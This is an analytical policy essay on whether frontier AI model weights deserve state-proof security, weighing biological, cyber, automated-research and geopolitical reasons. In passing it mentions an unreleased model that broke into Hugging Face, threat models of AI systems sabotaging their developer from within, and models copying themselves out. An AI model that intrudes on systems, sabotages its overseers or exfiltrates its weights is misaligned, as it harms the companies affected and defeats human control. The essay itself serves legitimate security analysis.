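Supporters of stronger security can reply that a short delay is valuable because it gives society time to prepare. Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". Britain has begun preparing by setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has also given partners in biodefence access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Securing the first model past a capability threshold keeps it from attackers while defenders can already use it.

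Buying time is a real benefit, but the formula already includes most of it. The years of exclusivity are the delay, and the delay prevents the harm that would have occurred in those years. Adding a separate benefit for "time bought" would count the same time twice.

Stronger security also does not usually change when everyone else gets the ability. If open-weight developers will reach it in four months, they will do so whether or not a state has stolen the first model. Vaccine factories and disease surveillance take years to build, so most of that work would still be unfinished by then. Defenders get their early warning by testing the new model, which they can do at any level of security.

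The reply is much stronger if a theft would lead to earlier public access, which could happen through a disguised release or if a company used the stolen model to improve an open-weight one. Security would then delay access for everyone, including novices, and the four-month lag observed today would partly depend on closed developers keeping their weights secret. Limits on publishing open-weight models would lengthen the delay further. In the invented example, these limits could move the required harm from the first row of the table towards the last without changing the cost of security.

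### Removing the knowledge before training

A developer might avoid much of the problem by filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the training data, which would make the model less useful for biological weapons. The model would never learn much of that material, so a thief could not recover it just by removing the refusals added after training, as they could if the knowledge were still in the model.

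*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main study of how well data filtering survives retraining. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about topics related to biological threats but did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about those topics, as a thief might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after ordinary training could withstand.

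Filtering also costs little. In the study, it added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. For a hypothetical $1 billion training run, 1 per cent is $10 million, or one five-hundredth of the $5 billion in the break-even sum.

But 300 million tokens is a modest amount for a state. By the usual rule of thumb, retraining a model of this size on that much text takes roughly nine hours on one advanced AI chip. A government could use thousands of chips, far more text and its own biologists' unpublished notes. The study did not establish how much retraining would restore the knowledge, or whether a frontier model hundreds of times larger would relearn it faster. The researchers also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

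Filtering should therefore hinder novices more than states. It would do little to stop a well-staffed weapons programme, which has the documents and the expertise to retrain a model. It would do more to limit the harm from a leaked copy, because most people who downloaded it would lack both. But one skilled group could retrain the model to restore the filtered knowledge, then publish it for everyone else to download.

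The biggest drawback of filtering may be the loss of legitimate uses. Much of the knowledge that could help someone make a pathogen also helps researchers develop vaccines and treatments. A company could limit this loss by training two models, a filtered one for general use and an unfiltered one for approved biologists. It would then have to guard the unfiltered model well, but a model with few users and no public access is much easier to isolate. The cost of guarding it would be due to biological risk alone.

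Other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, also reduce the harm left for SL4 to prevent. The United States introduced new screening rules in 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire. No cheap measure provides all of SL4's biological benefit, but each one makes SL4 harder to justify on cost. If filtering removed 60 per cent of the expected harm from a stolen model, the harm before filtering would have to be $125 billion a year, rather than $50 billion, for SL4 to pay for itself with a four-month lag.

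## Cyber capability, automated AI research and great-power rivalry as reasons

Short leads, weak evidence and readily available alternatives all reduce the biological benefit of protecting weights against states, and they can weaken the other three reasons too. To compare all four fairly, a developer has to consider who would want the model and be able to steal it, how soon they could get an equally good one elsewhere, and how well anyone can estimate the harm.

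### Cyber capability

States have an obvious use for a model that can break into computers. Their intelligence agencies hack foreign governments and companies all the time and can usually deny it. In the biological case, there is a mismatch between the people who could steal a model and the people who would gain from it. This hardly applies to hacking, because an agency that can defeat SL3 would also know how to use the model.

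The leading cyber powers already employ expert hackers, just as they employ biologists, but a stolen model could still add to what they can do because hacking takes a great deal of labour. An agency can attack only as many systems as its staff have time to study, while a stolen model could run as thousands of copies. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such a model in its "Critical" threshold. The model can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

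Google nevertheless recommends only "Security Level 2+" for a model that helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model. But it thinks defenders could respond to a theft with automated defences and society could adapt, so stronger security would probably not be worth slowing innovation. Google recommends the same level in biology for nearly the opposite reasons, since it considers the thieves there weak but the defences hard to build.

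Google's argument depends on timing. Defenders have to find the flaws, fix them and persuade people to install the fixes before the thief attacks. If a state steals the model secretly, nobody will know to respond. But defenders who have the same model can start work as soon as it exists, and software fixes can reach most users within weeks, while vaccine factories take years to build. A few months in which only defenders have the model could therefore permanently prevent much of the harm. This makes a short delay more valuable in cyber than in biology and is a reason to guard the weights closely during those months.

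*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, is less optimistic about defence. It argues that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. Both views could be right about different systems. Phones and web browsers update themselves, but power stations and hospitals often depend on old equipment that their operators cannot easily switch off to repair.

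### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI treated cyber capability as a reason for much stronger precautions. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI said it was introducing stronger protection and encryption for model weights, isolated test environments, tighter limits on access to networks and tools, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

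On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that many Astra and cyber research projects were still paused, waiting to meet the tougher standard. OpenAI had also stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run.

OpenAI evidently thought that cyber capability justified more precautions than it had been taking. This is weaker evidence that cyber capability justifies SL4 or SL5, because OpenAI named neither a RAND level nor a class of attacker. Many of the measures also protect outsiders from the model. For example, another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an isolated test environment helps prevent a repeat. Of the measures OpenAI listed, stronger protection and encryption of the weights is the one most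 clearly aimed at theft.

Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyber capability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each take a different position on how far cyber capability justifies protecting model weights, and none of them has publicly argued that it justifies SL5.

### The standalone test for cyber

The break-even calculation for biology also applies to hacking. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag in cyber capability at six to seven months. The same invented figures as before have a developer spending an extra $5 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of theft by 30 percentage points. With a lag of six and a half months, that spending would break even if a year of access caused about $31 billion more harm than the thief would have done with its own hackers and tools. That is roughly the cost of three NotPetya attacks.

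Three such attacks in a year are easy to imagine if a state uses a hacking model for wartime attacks. They are less likely if it uses the model for spying, which is what intelligence agencies mostly do. The financial cost of spying is also hard to estimate. Officials take the danger seriously. Mint's *AI national security threat* says that the US treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly held emergency briefings for bank executives in spring 2026 about the cyber risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

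A state might also have a good alternative to stolen weights at home. Mint describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which a model from the Chinese company Z.AI carried out complex cyberattacks in simulations. A Chinese agency that could use that model would gain from stealing an American one only to the extent that the American model was better.

Like biological risk, cyber capability therefore does not clearly justify protecting model weights against states on its own. The cyber case is stronger in one respect, because capable thieves would certainly use the model. But the worst cyberattacks so far have cost billions of dollars, while a pandemic can cost trillions. Someone who doubts that defenders can keep up, especially in infrastructure, could reasonably think the cyber risk justifies the cost of SL4. Justifying SL5 would require either much greater harm or a state that made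 the theft one of its top priorities.

### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research is most useful to a thief with many advanced chips and good engineers. Few organisations outside the leading companies have both, and a state can organise a theft for those that do or help them carry it out. The thieves who would gain most are therefore among the most capable, unlike at the novice threshold in biology, where the concern is that a model helps people with little expertise.

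Google raises its recommendation to SL3 for a model that has already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. An attacker with unrestricted access to such a model could more easily build stronger models and reach other dangerous capabilities, and Google thinks the effects on society could be long-lasting. It doesn't recommend a level above SL3 because it expects the speed-up to come from many models built into a company's working methods, so someone who took only the weights would not get the rest of that system.

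Google recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any team improving AI at Google, at about the same total cost. Google reasons that an attacker with enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond all of Google's other thresholds, perhaps with no effective defence against them. It accepts that SL4 may substantially slow innovation, a slowdown it was unwilling to recommend for biology or cyber. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) already recommended particularly high security for AI research capabilities because their uncontrolled spread could make it much harder for society to adapt.

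Anthropic also recommends roughly SL4. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. An acceleration that probably comes from automation also counts if it at least doubles the pace of progress and there are signs that progress would speed up further.

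Because growth compounds, doubling the rate of progress more than doubles what a developer gains in a year. Suppose that more computing power and better methods normally multiply a developer's effective training effort by nine in a year. At twice the rate, the developer would fit two years of growth into one and reach 81 times the original effort.

| What the model can do | Recommended security | Who recommends it |
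|---|---|---|
| Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | Google |
| Double the pace of AI progress, or replace a company's whole research staff at up to five times the cost | Roughly SL4 | Anthropic, for the industry |
| Fully automate any AI research team at about the same cost | SL4 | Google, for the industry |
| Make AI research ten times as fast | SL5 | Some writers on AI safety |

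Anthropic's wording at this threshold suggests a need for security beyond SL4. Anthropic wants developers to show that no user or team, including those "backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. SL4 would probably not stop such states' top-priority operations, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for such an operation. As at the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic leaves room for a higher level if the likely attackers make it necessary.

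Anthropic also treats automated research as the most demanding case in its security plans. Its "moonshot" security projects, aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers, appear under the automated research threshold and not under either biological one. Any protection they produced would guard a model's biological knowledge just as well, but their placement suggests that Anthropic did not consider biology its main reason for trying to stop the most determined states.

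The company held a different view in May 2025. When it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard that month, it explained that its threat models for automated research generally did not depend on stolen weights and instead involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within. Better protection against thieves does little about that danger, although Google points out that such protection can also stop a model from copying itself out of the company. The standalone test should count only the part of the danger from automated research that better security would prevent.

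### How large the harm would have to be

A stolen model's biological capabilities stop giving the thief an advantage once anyone can download an equivalent model. Stealing a model that can do AI research could have longer-lasting effects, because the thief can use it to build a better model, and then use that one to build another. Multiplying the yearly harm by a few months of exclusivity would leave out these later effects, so it makes more sense to estimate the expected harm from a single theft over all the years that follow.

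With the same invented costs, the company pays $5 billion to prevent an expected 0.3 thefts, so to break even, each theft must cause about $16.7 billion in expected harm. If the feared catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a theft has to raise its probability by only one in 600. Many people who worry about automated research would estimate a far larger increase. They fear a state could lose control of its AI or use it to develop weapons its rivals cannot counter.

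None of these people has experimental evidence for the figure. Nobody has measured how much a stolen model would speed up a rival's research, or how much that would raise the chance of a catastrophe. Biology has a randomized trial, though its participants used old models. It would be inconsistent to accept informed guesses about automated research but reject them for biology at the novel-weapons threshold. Automated research is more likely to pass the standalone test because the possible harm is larger and the relevant thieves want the model, not because the evidence is better.

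### A tenfold speed-up and SL5

Some writers on AI safety argue that a developer needs SL5 by the time its models make AI research ten times as fast. At that pace, a company would make more than five years of ordinary progress in six and a half months. A thief with similar resources could do the same, so one theft could erase a lead that once took years to build. States would presumably understand this and try correspondingly hard to steal the weights, so these writers do not think SL4 is enough. They also expect some states' efforts to exceed anything on RAND's scale soon afterwards.

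"Ten times as fast" can mean that AI software improves ten times as quickly, or that the company gets as much work done as if it had ten times the research staff. The second would produce a smaller gain if progress also depends on something scarce, such as chips for running experiments, because researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. A thief would then gain less too, and SL5 would be less urgent, though the same writers would still want it.

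This argument is compatible with Anthropic's recommendation of SL4, because Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. A developer could reasonably aim for SL4 at a twofold speed-up and SL5 at a tenfold one. But the first might quickly lead to the second, and if SL5 takes years to build, a company that waits for evidence of a tenfold speed-up will start too late.

Even if a company stopped theft of the model, an intelligence agency could still take over an employee's account and use the model on the company's own computers, for example to design weapons. The company therefore needs controls on what people inside it do with the model, as well as controls on copying it.

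### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A rival can catch up by learning how a developer trains its models, without obtaining the weights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so if a developer had kept a year's worth of improvements secret, a rival who learned them could do the same work with about a third of the chips.

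Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between stealing weights and stealing know-how. Stolen weights can be used immediately. Know-how is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but they can apply it to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models much better at following instructions. A company that stole it before publication would not have gained a finished model, but could have used it to improve every model it trained afterwards.

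Two recent cases show the limits of measures designed for weights. Mint reports that a court convicted a former Google engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. A cap on the data leaving a server would not stop someone from recording a conversation.

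This counts against SL5 for weights alone. If a company isolates its weights at great expense while its methods leak through conversations, a state can build a similar model after some delay. Protecting the methods to the same standard costs more and disrupts the work of many more people. The highest level of protection described by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes travel restrictions, on-site accommodation, and a ban on staff moving between the most sensitive projects. Their experts disagreed about whether such measures would be worth it. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or good value.

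If a model can automate research, its weights become more important again, because whoever has them can use the model to rediscover many of the methods. Studying the weights can also reveal some methods directly. So if automated research is the reason for SL5, weights and know-how have to be protected together, and the standalone test should compare the benefit with the cost of protecting both. If this doubled the cost in the example to $10 billion, a theft would have to raise the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 300 for the spending to be justified.

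### The lead that a theft would erase

The argument from great-power rivalry is usually about the United States and China. An American company could spend years and billions of dollars getting ahead, only for Chinese intelligence to copy its model in an afternoon. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from a careers-advice non-profit, estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American ones did six and a half months earlier. It quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts".

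Some people value the lead because they want the United States to have better weapons and a stronger economy than China. Hendrycks and colleagues describe what a large advantage might bring, including ways to locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would threaten the nuclear deterrents that depend on them. Others value the lead for safety, because a developer that is comfortably ahead can slow down and test its models without falling behind.

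One advocate of strong security gives an example that shows how much the safety argument depends on theft. In it, a leading developer has a model that automates most AI research, and needs eight more months at full speed to reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A rival has a fifth of the leader's computing power. Without a theft, the rival needs at least 12 months to build a similar model. It would then probably need years more to reach superintelligence, but the leader cannot rule out five months.

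| | Without a theft | After a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time for the rival to match the leader's present model | 12 months | 0 |
| Shortest further time for the rival to reach superintelligence | 5 months | 5 months |
| Time the leader can count on | 17 months | 5 months |
| Time the leader needs at full speed | 8 months | 8 months |
| Time the leader needs with half its computing power on safety | 16 months | 16 months |

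Without a theft, the leader can spend half its computing power on safety and still finish first. After a theft, it might lose even at full speed, so it has a strong incentive to abandon caution. Preventing the theft would also give the two sides an extra year to negotiate.

The numbers are invented, and real ones could make a theft matter less. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If progress depended only on computing power, work that took eight months with American chips would take more than ten years with China's. But the Chinese government could combine its chips in one project, while several companies share the American total. And if a year's worth of secret improvements in method makes computing power three times as effective, obtaining them would in effect cut a 16-fold disadvantage to about fivefold.

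### Other ways to lose the lead

Chinese companies have stayed within about half a year of American ones, although nobody has publicly documented China stealing frontier weights. One explanation is distillation, which requires a model's answers but not its weights. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based companies of distilling American models. A joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

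SL4 would do little to stop distillation, since the people extracting the answers can pose as ordinary customers. But the gap of six and a half months remains despite distillation, so preventing a theft would still protect that much of the lead. If American companies found a way to block distillation, the gap would presumably grow and the weights would be worth more to a thief, which would make securing them more valuable. Blocking distillation would likewise be more valuable if the weights were secure.

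Theft may also be happening already. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, is "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside American AI companies. This is his judgement, not a documented finding. If Coxon is right, controls on insiders are more valuable than a company would think from known incidents, but a spy who is already trusted is harder to stop.

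Whether rivalry passes the standalone test depends on who applies it. An American government that regards Chinese superiority as a disaster could justify SL5 for this reason alone. A company would bear most of the cost while the country received most of the benefit, so it would spend less than its government would like. Someone who gives everyone's interests equal weight would count only the harm that a shift of power between countries might cause, such as a war or a more reckless race, and not the shift itself. Everyone would count a pandemic as a loss, so the biological reason depends less on national loyalty.

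### Could better security make the race worse?

Some people think that rivals who cannot see each other's models will race harder. Suppose two countries are equally advanced, but each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other is far ahead. Each speeds up in case it is behind, and takes the other's acceleration as confirmation that it is. If both could inspect or even steal the other's best model, they would know they were level. A developer might also be less eager to race ahead if it expected competitors to copy the result immediately. On this view, it could be best for all the major powers to have access to the leading models.

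The comparison is with nuclear arms control, in which each side benefits from knowing how many warheads the other has. Critics reply that a country that steals a model can use it, whereas counting a rival's warheads provides only information. The stolen model can also help to build the next one. And a country with several thousand warheads gains little from more, while nobody knows of a similar point at which better AI stops being useful.

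A government could give its rival information about a model without giving away the weights, for example by letting inspectors use the model under supervision. But nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the inspectors are testing the real model and not a deliberately weakened one. Better inspection would weaken the case for tolerating theft, but for now spying may give the rival some reassurance that inspection can't.

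When the government secures the models also matters. Few people expect the American government to leave such models exposed forever. If China steals an important model and the government then secures the company, the United States may race to regain its lead with China close behind. Securing the company before a theft preserves the lead and gives the United States more room to slow down or bargain. But this assumes that the government would use the lead for that purpose, when it could instead use it to gain dominance.

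Hendrycks and colleagues raise a related objection, although they favour strong protection of weights against terrorists. They think AI powers already deter one another by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sees a rival close to overwhelming superiority could corrupt the rival's training runs, attack its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. In their view, no state dares to try for a monopoly because all of them know this.

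Such deterrence requires each side to remain vulnerable and to know what the other is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that neither could feel safe enough to strike first. They suggest that states similarly agree not to fortify their largest data centres. They rank stealing weights alongside covert sabotage on their escalation ladder, below open cyberattacks and bombing.

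SL5 would make spying and covert sabotage much harder, but a data centre would still be vulnerable to open attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles, and that building underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. With SL5 in place, a worried rival would know less and have fewer options short of an open attack, which could make a crisis more dangerous. A state that adopts SL5 can reduce this risk by accepting inspections, but it has to arrange them before its rival becomes alarmed.

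### Security and concentrated power

Strong security can also leave a dangerous amount of power with whoever controls the model. If only one company or government has the model, its leaders might use it against political opponents or other countries. Someone who fears this more than AI escaping human control may prefer several competing projects, and would regard a theft as less of a disaster.

However, theft is a poor way to share power. The weights go to whoever is best at stealing, usually another intelligence service, and the public has no say in how that service uses them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could help a government establish a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow. If a theft gave two governments this ability, people in both countries would be at risk.

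Stronger security can limit the power of a company's own leaders. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic recommends controls that would prevent even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, from misusing models. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems check the logs for suspicious behaviour. These measures would have to be independent of the people they restrain. If the chief executive decides who reads the logs, isolation meant to stop spies could also shut out auditors, journalists and worried employees.

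These objections make rivalry the least dependable of the four reasons. For biology, cyber and automated research, people mainly disagree about how much security would help, but some informed people think it could do harm in the case of rivalry. Anyone who agrees with them should subtract that harm in the combined test.

### Interactions that strengthen the biological case

The belief that SL3 keeps weights from terrorists assumes that terrorists will remain weaker hackers than states, but AI could change this. SL3 relies mainly on software, and a model at OpenAI's Critical threshold could give a criminal syndicate or terrorist group as many unknown software flaws as states have now. The group would still lack a state's spies and influence over suppliers, but it might no longer need them to defeat SL3.

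Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a terrorist group with the weights would cause 100 units of biological harm. If the group has a 1 per cent chance of stealing them at SL3, moving to SL4 can prevent at most 1 unit of expected harm. If AI models that can hack raise the chance at SL3 to 10 per cent, but the chance at SL4 is only 1 per cent, SL4 prevents 9 units. The biological case for SL4 would then no longer depend on what states do with stolen models.

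This change could come soon after the first powerful hacking models, because open-weight developers are only months behind. Defenders will have such models too, and a company that uses them to fix its systems may keep its SL3 barriers strong. But an attacker needs only enough unfixed flaws to get in, so the company has to fix every important one. A company that considers SL3 adequate should therefore test it regularly against the best available hacking models.

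Automated research strengthens the biological case in another way. Anthropic warns that it could make all the other dangers in its table, including biological weapons, "develop very quickly". A thief could steal a model with little knowledge of pathogens and use it to develop one with a great deal. Filtering the training data would then protect even less against a capable state. If the thief's research outpaced that of open-weight developers, its biological advantage could also last longer than today's lag of several months.

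Rivalry strengthens the biological case for SL5 because it gives leading powers a motive to make stealing the weights a top priority, which biology alone would not. China's approach to releasing models also makes it more likely that the stolen abilities would end up in a published model. 80,000 Hours notes that most Chinese AI companies release their best models for anyone to download, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that this is a deliberate strategy with state support. The committee also thinks the strategy has entered a money-making phase, so companies may start to keep their best models private.

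### Interactions that make biology redundant

The same connections can reduce how much biological risk adds to the case for protecting weights. If a state steals a research model and uses it to design a pathogen, the deaths count as harm from automated research as well as from biology. If the state uses the pathogen in a war over technological supremacy, they also count as harm from rivalry. All of these deaths count when a developer considers whether biological risk alone justifies protection, but they add nothing to the combined total if the developer has already counted them under another reason.

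If one stolen model leads to a cyberattack and later to an outbreak, the two do separate damage, and security that prevented the theft would have prevented both. Counting both benefits is double counting only if the same loss is included twice. Two disasters that would each destroy the same thing do overlap, but only slightly when both are unlikely. If one has a 2 per cent chance and the other an independent 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one is 4.94 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the two are added. Most of the overlap comes from harms that are part of the same chain of events, such as research that leads to weapons.

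Biological risk can also become redundant as a reason for protecting weights when a model reaches another risk threshold first. OpenAI tightened Astra's security because of its hacking ability, while the company rated its leading models only "High" in biology. The same security covers every ability in the weights, so biological risk can then justify more security only if it requires a higher level than the company has already adopted.

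Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at both its novel-weapons threshold and its automated-research threshold, so removing the biological threshold would not change the recommended level for a model that crosses both. If a tenfold speed-up in research calls for SL5, biology would have little influence on the level.

An agreement between governments could reverse this. Anthropic thinks developers under a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined such a regime and kept to it, much of the argument from rivalry for protecting weights would disappear, along with part of the argument from automated research. Terrorists and states outside the agreement would still be threats, and biology would account for a larger share of the remaining danger.

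Biological risk is also harder to replace as a reason for protecting weights when a model has few other dangerous abilities. A model trained only on genetic sequences, such as Evo 2, cannot carry out cyberattacks or improve its own training methods. If a company built a much more powerful successor and kept the weights private, biological risk would be almost its only basis for deciding how well to guard them.

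## Biological risk as the public justification

Developers recommend their strictest security for models that can automate AI research, but public arguments for protecting weights often begin with biological weapons. Some people conclude that biology is only the reason that is easiest to defend in public. That conclusion combines four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it would need |
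|---|---|
| Advocates cite biological risk more than any other reason | A count of the reasons given in a fair sample of speeches, policies and testimony |
| They cite it because it wins broad agreement | Planning documents, or advocates who change their emphasis to suit the audience |
| Their main reasons are different | Statements that rank the reasons, or choices that make sense only on other grounds |
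| Citing it misleads people | Listeners who believe something false as a result and would otherwise decide differently |

Someone who campaigns for a bypass might talk mostly about road deaths in the village, because everybody cares about them, even though she mainly wants less noise outside her own house. She would fit every row of the table except the last. She would mislead her neighbours only if she exaggerated the deaths, hid a fact that would change their minds, or knew that the bypass would not prevent the deaths.

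Nobody appears to have published a count of the reasons advocates give for securing weights. Official statements about dangerous AI tend to mention biology alongside other risks, as in two examples quoted in a Carnegie Endowment primer from September 2024. A 2023 American executive order described models that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control. A declaration signed by 29 countries expressed special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Biology is clearly among the leading reasons, but these examples do not show that it ranks ahead of cyberattacks.

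### What advocates have asked for

Biological risk is easy to demonstrate to officials. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container to a government building beside the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, according to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026). Casagrande said an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

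The same year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. He also asked the government to help secure AI models stored on companies' servers, both to preserve America's lead and to keep the technology from people who would misuse it.

The table shows how much protection advocates wanted when they put forward a biological argument.

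| Date | Source | Protection sought |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amodei's Senate testimony | Security against misuse and the loss of America's lead, with no level specified |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first scaling policy | Non-state attackers unlikely to succeed; states able to succeed only at significant expense |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | Controls against theft for a model rated "high" in biology or any other tracked risk, with no attacker specified |
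| September 2024 | Carnegie Endowment | In its biological example, theft by terrorists "highly unlikely" |
| April 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Security against well-resourced terrorists and ideological insiders, but not the most capable states |
| July 2026 | Anthropic's current policy | Precautions against opportunistic theft at the novice threshold; roughly SL4 at the novel-weapons threshold |

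Most of these biological arguments support protecting weights from terrorists and criminals, which is the purpose of SL3. The clearest exceptions are Anthropic's recommendation for models that could help create new weapons and Karnofsky's proposal for models that could improve several states' weapons programmes. Bioterrorism is therefore a reason to "secure the weights", but not necessarily a reason for SL5.

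The Carnegie Endowment primer explains "if-then commitments", which are promises to add specific safeguards if a model gains a certain ability. Its detailed example concerns a model that can advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon, and requires protection only against terrorists. Near the end, however, the primer describes security that could resist foreign intelligence services as "a major goal" of such commitments. Its reason is that a developer willing to steal weights and run them with few precautions might gain an advantage in a race.

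The primer therefore states both the goal and the reason for it. But it spends many pages on the biological example and only a paragraph on foreign intelligence services, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that biological risk is the reason for protecting weights against those services.

### An interest that all nations share

Hendrycks and colleagues appeal most explicitly to common ground, arguing that all nations, even those that are otherwise rivals, have an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. The United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, it also helped Russia contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar agreement not to publish the weights of any model that matches an expert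 virologist.

They reject protection against the most capable states, which they call "superpower-proof" security. They think it would take years of extreme effort and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of these companies. They also consider public release potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a rival superpower to make biological weapons.

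This position limits how far an international agreement based on biology could go. China can support keeping weights from terrorists without giving up anything it wants. It has much less reason to support SL4 or SL5 at American companies, because one purpose of those levels is to keep the weights from China. The biological argument has its widest support at SL3, but the disputed extra cost begins above that level. A coalition for SL4 or SL5 is easier to imagine inside the United States, since its members could all regard China as a threat.

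### Accusations of pretext

Critics who suspect a pretext are usually worried about open-weight models and regulation, not about SL4 or SL5. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of trying to capture AI regulation for their own benefit. He feared that talk of catastrophe would lead to a ban on open research. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would harm start-ups. Both were attacking warnings about AI in general, not just those about biological risk.

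A biological security rule could have the effect they feared even if nobody intended it. If the law required developers to keep every model past the novice threshold away from terrorists, nobody could publish the weights of such a model. A company that sells access could comply by improving its security, but a company that depends on open weights would have to change its business. Large companies could also spread the fixed costs of security over more income.

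NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a US government report, describes further drawbacks of restricting open weights. Fewer outsiders could examine the models, safety research could slow, and investment might move to countries with looser rules. The danger would also remain if those countries kept publishing comparable models. The software company Databricks told the NTIA that it considered a ban on open weights the biggest risk.

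Amodei replied to Sacks that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups with that law, but not to objections from a large company, such as Meta, that wants to publish its models.

Another reply is to separate theft from publication. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that some risks may be serious enough to justify better security for private models but not to justify giving up the benefits of open ones. Someone can therefore support SL4 for private weights and oppose restrictions on publishing. But this position is hard to defend on biological grounds alone if the published models are equally useful for making weapons.

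A company's motives do not determine whether its claims about biology are true. But its commercial interests are a good reason to discount results that only the company can check, and to put more weight on experiments that outsiders conduct and publish. The same caution applies to critics who earn money from open models or invest in start-ups. Motives are also often mixed. Hersman and Nelson think that genuine concern and the risk of legal liability have probably both influenced AI companies' commitments on weapons.

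### Evidence against a hidden motive

Google reserves SL4 for automated AI research, and Anthropic lists its most ambitious security projects only under that heading. These public documents show that biology is not the main reason for the strictest measures. If developers were using biology to disguise a demand for state-proof security, they would presumably recommend that level of security for biology.

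Anthropic has also publicised evidence that weakens the biological case. It supported the laboratory trial in which AI made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its quick tests could no longer show that biological risk was low, but were not enough to show that it was high. If Anthropic had merely wanted a frightening story, it would have had little reason to support a trial that might undermine it or to publicise ambiguous results.

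The same announcement contains the best evidence that advocates value biology for its power to persuade. Anthropic says it had hoped its capability thresholds would create more consensus about risk, giving biological weapons as an example. If a model crossed such a threshold, Anthropic planned to use the evidence to urge other companies and governments to act. This shows that Anthropic expected biological evidence to be persuasive, but not that it disbelieved the evidence or chose biology only for that reason.

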